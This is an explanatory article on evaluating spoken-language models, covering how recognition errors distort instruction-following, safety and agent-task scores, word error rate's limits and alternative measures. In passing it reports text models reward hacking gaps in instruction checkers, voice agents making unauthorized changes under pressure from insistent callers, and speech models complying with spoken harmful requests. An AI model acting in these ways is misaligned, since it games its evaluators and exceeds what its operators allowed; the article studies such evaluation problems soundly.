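# Separating speech-recognition errors from instruction-following failures in evaluations of spoken-language models

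## What happens between a spoken request and a scored answer?

A speech model, also called a speech LLM, audio LLM or spoken-language model, is a language model that takes audio directly as input. To evaluate one, researchers play it recorded requests, collect its replies and score them. A low score has at least two possible causes, and most scores don't distinguish between them. The model may have misheard the request, or it may have heard it correctly but failed to do what the speaker asked.

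Speech-recognition errors and instruction-following failures need different fixes. If a model mishears, its developer needs to improve the audio processing or train the model on more accents and noisier rooms. If it hears well but disregards half of the request, the developer has to change how it learns to follow instructions, and clearer audio won't help. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to know how well a model follows instructions, because an error caused by missing the word "not" isn't evidence that the model ignores them.

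*Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) defines instruction following as the ability to follow what a user specifies, including the action, any constraints and the style of the response. That definition is enough for typed requests, but for spoken requests it must add that the request first reached the model correctly. A mishearing is any loss or change of what was said before the model acts on it.

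### From the recording to the reply

Suppose someone says to an assistant, "List three fruits, in capital letters, without bananas." A good reply is "APPLE, PEAR, PLUM." An error can occur in recording the request, recognizing the words, following the instructions, speaking the reply (if it is spoken) or scoring it.

Many test recordings have no human speaker. For *VoiceBench*, a set of tests for voice assistants, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite written prompts into a form that a voice can read aloud. They then produced the audio with Google's text-to-speech software and checked it by hand. If a synthetic voice drops the second half of "without", the audio no longer matches the text used for scoring, and a model that hears the recording correctly will still give a wrong answer. Recordings of human speakers present other difficulties. For *Audio MultiChallenge*,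 Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) recorded 47 people talking without a script, and some of the conversations depend on a correction the speaker makes mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

Systems then differ in how they process the speech. In a pipeline, which papers often call a cascade, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes the speech, and a text-only language model receives only the transcript and answers it. One pipeline in *VoiceBench* joins Whisper-large-v3, a recogniser from OpenAI, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta. If the recogniser writes "with bananas", the text model gets a clear, grammatical request for the wrong thing, and the reply APPLE, PEAR, BANANA correctly follows that request. The recogniser's mistake is visible in the transcript, which anyone can read.

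A speech model has no transcript in the middle. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, reduce the many designs to a common scheme. The recording is a long row of numbers, 16,000 for each second at a common sampling rate. An audio encoder turns that row into a sequence of vectors. A connector, which the survey calls a modality adapter, usually shortens the sequence and converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for its own word pieces, or tokens. The third part is the backbone, the text language model on which the developers built the speech model. It takes the converted audio together with any written text and produces the reply one token at a time:

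next token = B( C( E(audio) ), text so far )

Here E is the encoder, C is the connector and B is the backbone. A matched pipeline is one whose text model is the speech model's own backbone. The pipeline above is the matched pipeline for LLaMA-Omni, a speech model in *VoiceBench*, because both use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), developers often freeze the encoder and the backbone during training, so only the connector learns to convert the encoder's output into input that a text-only model can use. The word "without" might become indistinct in the encoder or get lost when the connector shortens the sequence. Either way, the backbone works from vectors that a person can't simply read, and the boundary between recognizing speech and following instructions lies somewhere inside one network.

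Developers accept this because a transcript leaves out tone of voice and because, as Arora and colleagues note, errors can compound from one stage of a pipeline to the next. Both designs are in use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a pipeline, a single speech-to-speech model, and GPT-Live, in which one model handles the conversation and passes the reasoning to a separate backend.

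Even if the recogniser gets every word right, the model may still write "Apple, pear, plum", or list four fruits. One way to measure such failures is to give a text model the reference transcript, the correct written version of the speech. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) did this with 594 requests to an assistant that operates software tools. Each request called either for one particular command, such as setting a thermostat to 22, or for no command. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, got 17.7% of them wrong. A better recogniser could not have lowered that figure, because the transcripts were already perfect, but the result is weak evidence about today's best systems.

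Some formatting instructions don't suit spoken replies. Capital letters make no sound, and Gosai and colleagues observe that formatting tasks do not carry over naturally to voice. To score the content of a spoken reply, researchers commonly transcribe it first. Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Do What I Say*, used Whisper to transcribe generated speech, so a second recogniser can introduce errors into a correct reply. Speaking may also change the reply itself. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, OpenAI's GPT Realtime passed 23.45% of conversations when it answered in text and 20.35% when it answered in audio. The judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, received text in both cases. Over 452 conversations, that is 106 passes against 92, a difference that chance could produce, though two other OpenAI models also scored lower when they answered in audio.

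### Counting misheard words

The usual measure of a recogniser's hearing is the word error rate (WER). The evaluator aligns the transcript with the reference transcript and counts the wrong words (S, for substitutions), the missing words (D, for deletions) and the added words (I, for insertions). The sum goes over N, the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The fruit request has eight words. Suppose the recogniser outputs "list three fruits in the capital letters with bananas". It added "the" and wrote "with" instead of "without", so S = 1, D = 0, I = 1, and the WER is 2/8, or 25%.

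Both errors count the same, although the first is harmless and the second reverses the request. Wang and colleagues measured how much the effects of such errors can differ. They made single edits to the transcripts of 210 requests, matched so that only the role of the altered word differed. For example, changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" are each one substitution. Edits to function words such as "the" lowered the share of correct commands by 2.9 percentage points, edits to numbers by 21.9 points, and edits to negations by 25.7 points.

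*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents for business calls, makes a similar point about confirmation codes. One wrong character barely changes the WER but makes the code useless. This is a problem for tests of instruction following because their constraints consist largely of numbers, negations and particular words, and a recogniser with a low average WER can still misrecognise the word the score depends on.

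### Scoring the reply

A checkable constraint is a requirement that a program can verify, such as "answer in capital letters". The idea comes from the evaluation of text models. In 2023 evaluators relied heavily on human raters, who were slow and expensive, or on other language models, whose mistakes affected the scores. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing only what simple code can check. Its test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts.

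Two of those types match the fruit request almost word for word, one for replies entirely in capitals and one for forbidden words. The program checks that the reply has no lower-case letters and does not contain the string BANANA. The "three" requirement is harder to check, because the program can count items reliably only if the request also fixes a format such as bullet points. The program also cannot check whether an item, such as a plum, is a fruit.

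Even simple checks need some judgment. A reply that opens with "Sure, here are your fruits:" breaks the capitals rule if the rule is read literally. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the reply without its first line, without its last line, without asterisks for bold or italic type, and with every combination of these changes. The reply passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. They also count by constraint and by prompt. APPLE, PEAR, BANANA meets one of the two constraints above, so it gets half marks when counted by constraint and none when counted by prompt.

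*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes how later tests for text models, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, made the constraints more varied and combined them in more complex ways. Speech researchers still reuse IFEval. Chen and colleagues kept 345 of its prompts, all under 50 words, and dropped instructions that are hard to convey aloud.

*SEA-HELM Audio* (2026) shows how much a pipeline can lower the score on such prompts. On 105 English samples, the text model scored 97.14% with typed prompts and 69.52% when a synthetic voice read the prompts aloud and a recogniser transcribed them. The text model was the same in both cases, so the loss of 29 samples began before it received the request. *SEA-HELM Audio* attributes the loss to recognition errors, though a symbol that the synthetic voice never pronounced would have the same effect. Someone who saw only the second score would underestimate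 how well the model follows instructions.

The checking program only compares the reply with the original constraint, so it marks APPLE, PEAR, BANANA wrong whether the recogniser dropped half of a word in the request or the model ignored that word.

When no program can check the answer, a judge scores it, and the score can depend on which version of the request the judge reads. *EVA-Bench* measures faithfulness, which includes whether an agent's actions stay grounded in its instructions and in what the user said. The judge compares a pipeline's reply with the transcript its text model read, but compares a speech model's reply with what the caller meant to say. If both systems mishear a request as "with bananas" and list bananas, the pipeline is scored as faithful and the speech model is not. This rule is defensible because a speech model interprets the audio itself, but it means that faithfulness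 measures partly different things for the two kinds of system. A separate measure of whether the task ended correctly still catches the pipeline's mistake.

Some evaluators split the score instead. In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on spoken requests in videos and judged separately whether a reply addressed the right request and whether its content met the need. The best model, Gemini3.7-Flash, scored 59.6 out of 100 overall, passing 74.4% of the first judgments and 42.6% of the second. The first judgment covers more than hearing the words, because the model must also notice whom the speaker is addressing. OpenAI likewise advises developers who use GPT-Live to test input recognition, task outcomes and the intelligibility of spoken output separately.

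### Written instructions and spoken instructions

Researchers use "instruction following" for two different tests of speech models. Chen and colleagues distinguish audio analysis from voice assistants. In audio analysis, the user types an instruction about a recording. For example, the recording might be of a market trader calling out wares, with the typed instruction "List the fruits this person sells, in capital letters." With a voice assistant, the audio contains the instruction, as in the request for three fruits.

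If the model mishears "pear" as "bear" in the trader's recording, its list will contain a wrong item. But the instruction to use capitals came as text, so a misheard word can't explain a lower-case reply. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) relies on this property. When the instruction is spoken, a similar error can change the task, the number of items or the forbidden word, and the program still checks the reply against the original request. The percentage of replies that follow the capitals rule is therefore close to a pure measure of instruction following when the instruction is text, but it also depends on speech recognition when the instruction is spoken.

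Züfle and colleagues gave each model the same prompts as text and as speech, using prompts that native speakers wrote and recorded for tasks such as transcription and translation. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal transcribed the same recordings at a WER of 16.69% with written prompts and 332.41% with spoken ones. Wrong and missing words can account for at most 100 percentage points of a WER, so with spoken prompts the model added, on average, more than two words for every word in the recordings. Züfle and colleagues conclude that it cannot handle spoken instructions for this task. Not all speech models fail this way. Qwen2.5-Omni's WER, measured on a somewhat larger set of languages, rose only from 12.60% to 17.08%. WER normally measures how accurately a model recognizes speech, but Phi-4's score with spoken prompts mostly reflects that it did something other than transcribe. The score doesn't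 show whether the model misheard the spoken prompt or heard it and did not follow it.

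## How does a mishearing come to be scored as a failure to follow instructions?

A mishearing distorts an instruction-following score most when the misheard request still makes sense. The model might ask the speaker to repeat a garbled request, but it will answer one that seems sensible. An evaluator who compares that answer with the original request will conclude that the model failed to follow the instruction.

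### How a request changes before the model acts on it

Sometimes the transcript is missing only one word. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a new measure of transcript errors by deleting the word "not" from short requests. In one, the speaker has decided not to take the 9:40 flight and asks for the earlier one. Without "not", the speaker has decided to take the 9:40 but still asks for the earlier one. An assistant that books the 9:40 has made a reasonable guess about a contradictory request, but compared with the original request, it looks as if the assistant ignored an instruction. In another request, the speaker is "not worried about the price", and deleting "not" changes only the reason for the booking, although the word error rate (WER) is 5.3% in both cases.

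Lost negations are common in long recordings. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, ran 272 simulated medical consultations through a pipeline that writes clinical notes, with Whisper-large-v3 as the recogniser. Even with clean audio, 19% of the transcripts got the negation of at least one clinical detail wrong. Loud background talkers raised that to 51%. The consultations last more than eleven minutes on average, so the risk is much smaller for a ten-second request. Steady background noise added only 0.71 percentage points to the WER, but with the same text model and settings it nearly doubled the share of notes that a judge rated unsafe, from 13.6%.

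Names, numbers and codes are vulnerable because a wrong value usually fits the sentence as well as the right one. For example, "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". In the clinical transcripts, the "3 or 4 flights of stairs" a patient could climb became "three or four steps" after Jiang and colleagues added noise, and two hours of pain became two days. A speech model can make the same kind of error. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes an example in which Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small speech model, had to extract an action and its details from a noisy spoken command. The model got the action right but replaced "rap" with "rock". The most likely explanation is that it misheard the word, but the output would be the same if it had heard "rap" correctly and made a mistake when writing the value down.

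A longer loss can remove a whole clause, such as "without bananas" in the fruit request. Poor connections cause such gaps, which Chen and colleagues simulated in *VoiceBench* by deleting random parts of the speech signal. Long requests can also lose clauses. Chen and colleagues capped their recordings at 30 seconds because some voice assistants could not process longer ones. A user who talks for 40 seconds and mentions the format last could lose the part that a program checks. The missing clause may also be a correction. One of the test questions is "What's the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon?" If the four words after "nocebo" are lost, a model that defines the nocebo phenomenon has answered the question it received, but not the one the user asked.

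A model can also get every word right but misjudge who is talking to whom. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) reports such a case for Lychee-FD, a speech model that listens while it talks. The user briefly asked someone else in the room about food, and the model broke off its explanation to answer, which from the user's side meant abandoning the task. A transcript with a WER of zero would not have prevented this unless it also showed who was talking to whom.

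Wrong-speaker errors matter more as models improve. *MSU-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about conversations among several people. On its second tier, choosing the wrong speaker accounted for 67% of the errors of Gemini-3-Flash, one of the stronger models, while failures to follow instructions played a minor part. A model may fail to tell two voices apart, or it may tell them apart but misjudge whom the user is addressing, which is not a mishearing. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores the handling of irrelevant speech in two steps. The model must stay silent during that speech, then leave its content out of the later answer. A model that stays silent while a roommate talks about dinner but then mentions the dinner in its answer passes only the first step.

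Finally, a system can produce words that nobody spoke. Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, is a language model guided by the audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) explains that the decoder has no token for silence, so it has to stop generating text instead, which it does badly. All three OpenAI versions in that test produced text for every one of 1,810 clips of silence, music and other non-speech sounds. An earlier test, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), found invented text in 40.3% of about 301,000 runs. The figures differ partly because the earlier test ignored outputs that contained only punctuation or symbols, while the later one counted any output.

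Speech models also invent speech. In *MECAT* (2025), which lists model outputs for two silent clips, Audio Flamingo 3 described a man saying "Thank you" beside a waterfall, and Gemini-3-Pro described a dramatic monologue in one of the two. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly found no speech in either. According to *HalluAudio* (2026), the inventions are typically fluent and specific, which makes them hard to spot. Invented words can also appear alongside real speech. In one of the noisy clinical transcripts, a complaint about a sore ankle continues with a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug that the patient never mentioned. If invented words are added to a voice assistant's request in this way, the model has an extra instruction to follow, and the evaluator sees an off-topic answer.

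### One score, two different models

Three probabilities are enough to show how these errors disappear into a score. Let h be the chance that the model hears the request correctly, f the chance that it follows a request it has heard, and g the chance that it passes anyway after a mishearing. A pass comes about in one of two ways. Either the model hears the request and follows it, with probability h × f, or it mishears the request and passes regardless, with probability (1 − h) × g. Together:

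success = hf + (1 − h)g

Take two imaginary models. Model A mishears 15% of requests but follows instructions well. Model B hears almost everything and follows less of it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the request (h) | 85% | 98% |
| Follows a request it has heard (f) | 90% | 79% |
| Passes after a mishearing (g) | 10% | 10% |
| **Score** | **78.0%** | **77.6%** |
| Failures after a mishearing | 13.5% | 1.8% |
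| Failures after correct hearing | 8.5% | 20.6% |
| Score if hearing were perfect | 90% | 79% |

Model A's pass rate is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.780. Model B's is 0.98 × 0.79 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.7742 + 0.002 = 0.7762. On the 345 spoken IFEval prompts in *VoiceBench*, these rates would give 269 passes for A and 268 for B. Yet about 60% of A's failures begin with a mishearing, compared with about 8% of B's. Perfect hearing would add 12 points to A's score and about 1.4 to B's.

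Many other pairs of h and f fit as well. With g at 10%, a score of 78% could come from a model that hears everything and follows 78% of it, from one that hears about 76% and follows all of that, or from one anywhere in between. Collecting more test prompts reduces the uncertainty about the score but doesn't help identify the right pair. An evaluator needs to measure h or f separately to do that.

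The formula can also be written as

success = f − (1 − h)(f − g)

The second term is the amount by which the score understates instruction following. It grows with the share of misheard requests and shrinks as it becomes easier to pass without hearing the request correctly. For Model A, it is 0.15 × 0.80, or 12 points.

A model rarely hears a request perfectly or misses it entirely, so an evaluator applying the formula to a real test has to decide which hearing errors count. Also, f describes only the requests that the model heard correctly. If long requests with many constraints are harder both to hear and to follow, the correctly heard requests will be easier on average, and f will be higher than the model's score on the full set of written prompts.

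### Passing without having heard

The value of g depends heavily on the test. Suppose a model hears "fruits" as "flutes" and answers "PICCOLO, ALTO, BASS". The reply is in capitals and does not mention bananas, so it passes both automatic checks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that standard tests of checkable constraints focus on compliance and largely leave out whether the reply answers the request. The paper studies text models that learn to exploit this gap, but the gap also lets a speech model pass after mishearing the subject. The value of g is more predictable on multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, roughly what most of the openly available speech models in *VoiceBench* scored on spoken multiple-choice questions in 2024.

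Context can also help a model answer a misheard question. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, gave text models a written passage and a transcribed question about it. In Korean, one wrong character can turn "the calendar of the Qing dynasty" into "the calendar of the first dynasty". In the 1,206 cases where the transcript was wrong by exactly one character, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the expected answer 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the full set of 1,500 questions when they were written correctly. The passage presumably helped, since a text about the Qing calendar leaves few other calendars the question could mean, and some of the wrong characters will have been harmless. Telling the model that the question might contain transcription errors did not help.

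If g were 53%, model A would score 84.5% and model B 78.5%, although neither would hear or follow instructions any better than in the comparison above. An easily guessed test thus raises the score of the model with the worse hearing more, because that model mishears more requests and can pass some of them by chance.

When a request is harmful, the model should recognize this and refuse. A model that misunderstands the request may give an irrelevant answer instead, and a judge who looks only for harmful content will count that answer as safe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) warns that such answers inflate safety scores and recommends checking first whether the model understood the request.

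Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, had a judge label separately whether an answer was harmful and whether it related to the request. They call a harmless answer to a misunderstood request "safe by accident". Of the eight models they tested, GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers, 1.1%, but another 9.9% were safe by accident. Subtracting both groups, and a further 3.2% that the judge found controversial, leaves 85.8% of requests that it understood and discouraged. The same subtraction gives 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 87.8% for Qwen3-Omni, so GPT-realtime-2 drops from first to third. These figures don't show how it would have answered the requests it misunderstood. Some of the misunderstandings were also not mishearings, because some requests were typed and came with irrelevant audio.

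Another scoring rule has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an irrelevant answer counted as a failure to refuse. LLaMA-Omni's refusal rate fell from 98.46% for written requests to 11.35% for spoken ones. Chen and colleagues take such drops as a sign that some speech models comply with spoken requests they would refuse in writing. They may well be right, but a search for refusal phrases can't distinguish a harmful answer from an answer to some other question.

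In the formula, f is now the chance that the model refuses a harmful request it has understood. The value of g is close to 100% if a judge checks responses for harmful content, and close to zero if responses are searched for refusal phrases. A model with h = 85% and f = 90% would score 91.5% with the judge and 76.5% with the phrase search. The first score is higher than f, so mishearing has improved the model's safety score.

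### How one wrong value grows in an agent that uses tools

A misheard word in a question usually spoils one answer, but an agent that looks up records and changes bookings carries the error into its next steps. Such an agent also often needs several exact values to finish a task. If it hears each character of a six-character code correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole code right 89% of the time (0.98 to the sixth power) and two such codes right 78% of the time. The problem can start as early as the caller's identity check, where agents also failed in τ-Voice, a test of voice agents.

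Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, compared speech with text directly. They used the airline, retail and telecoms customer-service tasks from an existing text test, τ²-bench, and added similar banking tasks. One copy of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, a model that takes and produces both text and audio, played the caller, and another played the agent. The two talked either in text or in audio, while the tasks, the tools and the rule for success stayed the same. The agent's tool calls were written text in both versions, so a wrong order number in a call had to come from the agent's mishearing or reasoning, rather than from a bad connection between the agent and the database.

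An agent must pass every check to succeed, and there is no partial credit. Depending on the task, the checks cover things such as whether the database ends in the right state and whether the caller received the required information. An agent has 50 steps and scores zero if it runs out.

| Share of runs with the problem | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value taken from the caller | 32% | 2% |
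| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated loop of the same failing call | 29% | 18% |

Fan and colleagues describe how a mishearing leads to a failing score. The caller reads out an order number, and the agent gets one character wrong. It picks the right tool and puts the number in the right place, but the database has no such order and returns an error. The agent repeats the identical call until it runs out of steps. It scores zero, the same as an agent that heard the number correctly and never tried to look it up.

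The increase in wrong values, from 2% to 32%, is hard to explain by anything other than the audio channel. The precise figures are less certain, because Fan and colleagues do not state how many runs they annotated or who annotated them, and they report no check that the simulated caller pronounced the values correctly. If the caller's synthetic voice garbled a digit, the annotators may have attributed the error to the agent. The tool errors and loops also have causes other than mishearing, since they occurred in 26% and 18% of the text runs, respectively. In speech, the agent also sometimes made unauthorized changes under pressure from an insistent caller, which is unrelated to mishearing. Fan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened in text.

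Even if a mishearing causes the first failed call, repeating that call fifty times is a separate problem. Fan and colleagues then trained the agent in their spoken environment, with a small reward for each successful tool call and a small penalty for each failed one. They tested it on τ-Voice, which uses different voices and a different simulated caller. The share of tasks it completed rose from 24% to 53%. It recovered from 62% of its mishearings, up from 42%, and got stuck in loops in 5% of tasks, down from 14%. It had also started to ask callers to spell their names and to look up a record by another detail when the first one failed, though neither behavior was specifically rewarded.

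## How can one tell whether the model heard the instruction?

To measure how well a model follows spoken instructions, an evaluator has to know which ones it heard correctly. A pipeline produces a transcript, which the evaluator can compare with a reference transcript to calculate the word error rate (WER). A speech model produces no transcript, so the evaluator needs other evidence of what it heard.

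### What the word error rate misses

Suppose a caller says, "Please move my booking to the Friday morning flight and keep the same aisle seat. My confirmation code is Q 7 D 4 M 2." Counting each character of the code as a word, the request has 25 words. If the recogniser writes T instead of D, it has made one substitution, and the WER is 1/25, or 4%. That is low, but the airline has no booking under the incorrect code, so the agent can't do anything the caller asked.

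Another caller makes the same request but adds "um", "so", "uh" and "you know", which brings it to 30 words. The recogniser omits these five extra words and transcribes the rest correctly. The WER is now 5/30, or 16.7%, more than four times as high as before, even though the text model receives the request without errors.

Formatting can also raise the WER without changing the request. Wang and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation before counting errors, but did not convert numbers. If a recogniser wrote "twenty two" where the reference transcript had "22", this would therefore have counted as two errors, a substitution and an insertion.

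WER is somewhat informative. When Wang and colleagues paired three recognisers with the same text model, the share of correct commands fell from 74.9% to 73.2% to 71.9% as WER rose from 6.3% to 7.2% to 8.1%. But WER is an average, so it doesn't show which requests went wrong. The command was wrong in 20 of 42 cases where the transcript contained a misrecognised negation, 35 of 104 where it contained a misrecognised number, and 19 of 201 where it contained a misrecognised function word such as "the". Some transcripts contained several errors, so these counts overlap.

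Wang and colleagues also tested how well different descriptions of an error predict whether it will spoil the command. They scored the predictions by the chance that a harmful error gets a higher predicted risk than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.50. Predictions based on the share of words changed, the type of edit, the length of the request and the test it came from scored 0.62. Adding two measures of how much the meaning had changed raised the score to 0.70. Adding whether the error hit a word that the command depended on gave 0.73, and adding that word's role, such as number or negation, gave 0.78. The comparison puts WER at some disadvantage because every altered transcript contained exactly one edit. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator should check which words changed before counting how many did.

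An older experiment with household robots found no clear link between WER and success in identifying the speaker's goal. In *SIFToM*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) played noisy, accented or mispronounced requests to several systems, which had to work out what the speaker wanted fetched. Google's Gemini had a WER of 27% and a pipeline with Whisper had 39%, yet both identified the right goal 64% of the time. Across the seven sets of results, including one from human listeners, the correlation between WER and accuracy was −0.12 (p = 0.79).

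That result partly reflects extra information that some systems received about what the speaker was doing. A robot that sees someone making a salad can guess "tomato" even if the transcript has "potato". The system that Ying and colleagues designed used such clues to reach 74% with the same Whisper transcripts, which had a 39% WER. It was more likely to succeed after a mishearing, which corresponds to a higher g in the formula for the score.

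### Counting the names, dates and codes

Bogavelli and colleagues therefore added a measure to *EVA-Bench* that covers only the details a task depends on, which they call key entities. A judge picks out the names, dates, codes and similar details in the caller's speech and checks whether the pipeline transcribed each one correctly. The judge compares meaning rather than spelling, so "May 3" would match "the third of May". If the key entities in the airline request are the day and the code, the fluent caller's transcript scores 50% and the hesitant caller's scores 100%, even though the fluent caller's transcript has the lower WER.

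The recognisers in *EVA-Bench* got between 59% and 78% of key entities right, except for ElevenLabs' Scribe, which got close to 100%. Across the seven pipelines, accuracy on key entities correlated strongly with the share of tasks completed (r = 0.93, p = 0.002). The pipelines that got fewer than 70% of key entities right completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others.

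The correlation of 0.93 comes from only seven pipelines, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.59 to 0.99 under the usual approximation. The true correlation could be much weaker, though it is unlikely to be zero. Two of the pipelines shared a recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, so the result covers only six recognisers. Bogavelli and colleagues found similar correlations in each of their three business settings, but those came from the same seven pipelines.

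The correlation also does not show that better speech recognition caused the better results, because the pipelines used different text models. The three that completed the most tasks used Gemini-3-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4. The three that completed the fewest used Gemma-4-26B, Haiku-4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. If the better recognisers were paired with the better text models, the correlation would appear even if recognition made no difference.

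The two pipelines with Nova-3 show how much the rest of the system matters. They transcribed key entities with about equal accuracy, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5%. The GPT-5.4 pipeline did better even though it went silent and failed to finish in about 36% of its conversations, often after a short turn such as "Yes, that's correct." Those silences also caused task failures, which an evaluator who looked only at transcription accuracy would miss.

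Changing the audio while keeping each pipeline the same gives better evidence about cause. Bogavelli and colleagues gave the caller a French accent in 90 of their scenarios. The pipelines' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average, while none of the three speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. The change in audio must have caused the pipelines' loss, but the accented caller also had a different voice, so the accent may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues isolate the effect more precisely with single-word edits.

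Key-entity accuracy, which checks items such as names, dates and codes, suits business calls better than general tests of instruction following. It does not cover "without", "not" or "in capital letters", so a transcript could have every entity right and still reverse the request. To test instruction following, an evaluator would need to list the words in each request that state its constraints.

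### Checking the value an agent writes down

Speech models that use tools leave some written evidence of what they heard. If a caller reads out an email address and the model enters it in a database, a program can compare the entry with the correct address.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) has 200 tasks built around this idea. In a typical task, an agent phones a simulated customer to ask for one missing value, such as a name, a date or a medication. The agent uses a tool that the customer can't hear to log each value it captures, and submits the final value once. A program compares the first and final values with the correct one, character by character.

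The first value captured was wrong for 69% of fields with OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 on its highest reasoning setting, 65% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 42% with xAI's Grok. A matched agent that conversed in text passed all 200 tasks, so the voice agents' errors did not come from misunderstanding the task. Their error rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary conversation because half the values were deliberately difficult, such as rare names and long codes.

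An agent can also get the first value wrong without mishearing it, since someone who hears an invented company name perfectly may still not know how to spell it. Agents got invented names right under all three sets of sound conditions in only 3% of cases, compared with 60% for dates, which have a predictable form. A careful agent could recover by asking the customer, who would spell the name correctly. Human raters reviewed 90 failed calls and attributed 81 of the failures to the agent. They agreed that 42 of these were transcription errors and 16 were logic errors, but disagreed on the type of 15 others.

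The method works only when the model has to write down a value. The instruction "Answer in capital letters" produces no such value, so the only evidence of whether the model heard it is the reply that the evaluator is trying to explain.

### Asking the model for a transcript

Many voice services display a transcript beside the model's reply, but the transcript can come from a different model. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide" because it may differ from the speech model's interpretation. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) includes an example where the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" but the speech model correctly replies about an auto accident. A developer using Google's service reported a more misleading case in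 a forum post, *Gemini Live API*. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model had answered what the user said, "My wifi doesn't work."

An evaluator who trusted such a transcript could blame mishearing for a failure that had another cause. An evaluator could also wrongly rule out mishearing, because a perfect transcript from a separate recogniser doesn't show that the speech model heard the instruction correctly.

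The usual alternative is to ask the speech model itself to transcribe the recording. OpenAI's guide describes how to do this with a second request to the same model, outside the conversation. The suggested prompt tells the model not to answer the user, translate, correct grammar, fill in unclear passages or add comments. A conversational model might do any of these things instead of transcribing, and they would count as recognition errors in a WER calculated from its output.

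A request to transcribe is itself an instruction, and a model can fail to follow it. Phi-4-multimodal's WER of 332% with spoken prompts was an extreme case. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) provides a clearer one. It compared versions of a speech model for Southeast Asian languages before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. On a set of Indonesian recordings, the WER rose from 8.7% to 48.7% after the training, but the reasoning version had translated 38.2% of the recordings instead of transcribing them. Without those outputs, its WER was 12.8%.

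Most of the apparent loss of hearing was therefore a failure to do the task as asked, although the remaining recordings may have been easier than the ones the model translated. Meanwhile, the reasoning version got better at following spoken instructions, and its score on Alpaca Audio, a set of spoken requests, rose from 63 to 75. An evaluator who used the transcripts to measure hearing would have concluded that the model now heard far worse but followed instructions better.

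Translation does not explain every increase in WER. On conversations that mix Mandarin and English, the WER rose from 18.0% to 47.5%, and leaving out the translated outputs lowered it only to 46.1%. MERaLiON Team also found that the reasoning version tends to edit and correct what people say. On recordings in which speakers of Singlish, the variety of English spoken in Singapore, switched languages, its WER rose from 36.7% to 58.6%. The team also measured the rate of wrong and missing words alone, which fell slightly, from 29.2% to 27.3%. The extra errors were therefore added words, which are poor evidence that the model had missed anything.

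Even a model that follows instructions may process a recording differently when it transcribes and when it answers. In the common design, the encoder and connector process the audio without access to the written prompt, so the backbone receives the same vectors for both tasks but combines them with a different prompt each time. A correct transcript therefore shows that the backbone could recover the words, perhaps with help from context, but not that it used them when it wrote the answer. A wrong transcript doesn't prove that the words were missing from the vectors, because the model may have made the error while writing the transcript.

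Asking a model to repeat aloud what it heard adds another possible error, because the model can hear the words correctly and still say them wrong. Brückner (2026), in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, describes how Parloa, which sells voice agents, at first used this method to test OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. In Brückner's illustration, a caller gives the booking reference AB7K42. The model captures it correctly and the right value is available to the booking system, but the model says "AB7K4" to the caller. In some tests, changing the prompt moved the accuracy of repeated values by as much as 40 percentage points, and differences in hearing can't explain all of that change.

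Parloa then compared the model's own input transcript with the value the model passed to other software. For codes in English and German, the two matched apart from capitals and punctuation, so the company adopted the transcript as its measure. This check is sensible because it compares the transcript with something the model acted on. It worked for one model and one kind of content, and Brückner recommends repeating it for each new version.

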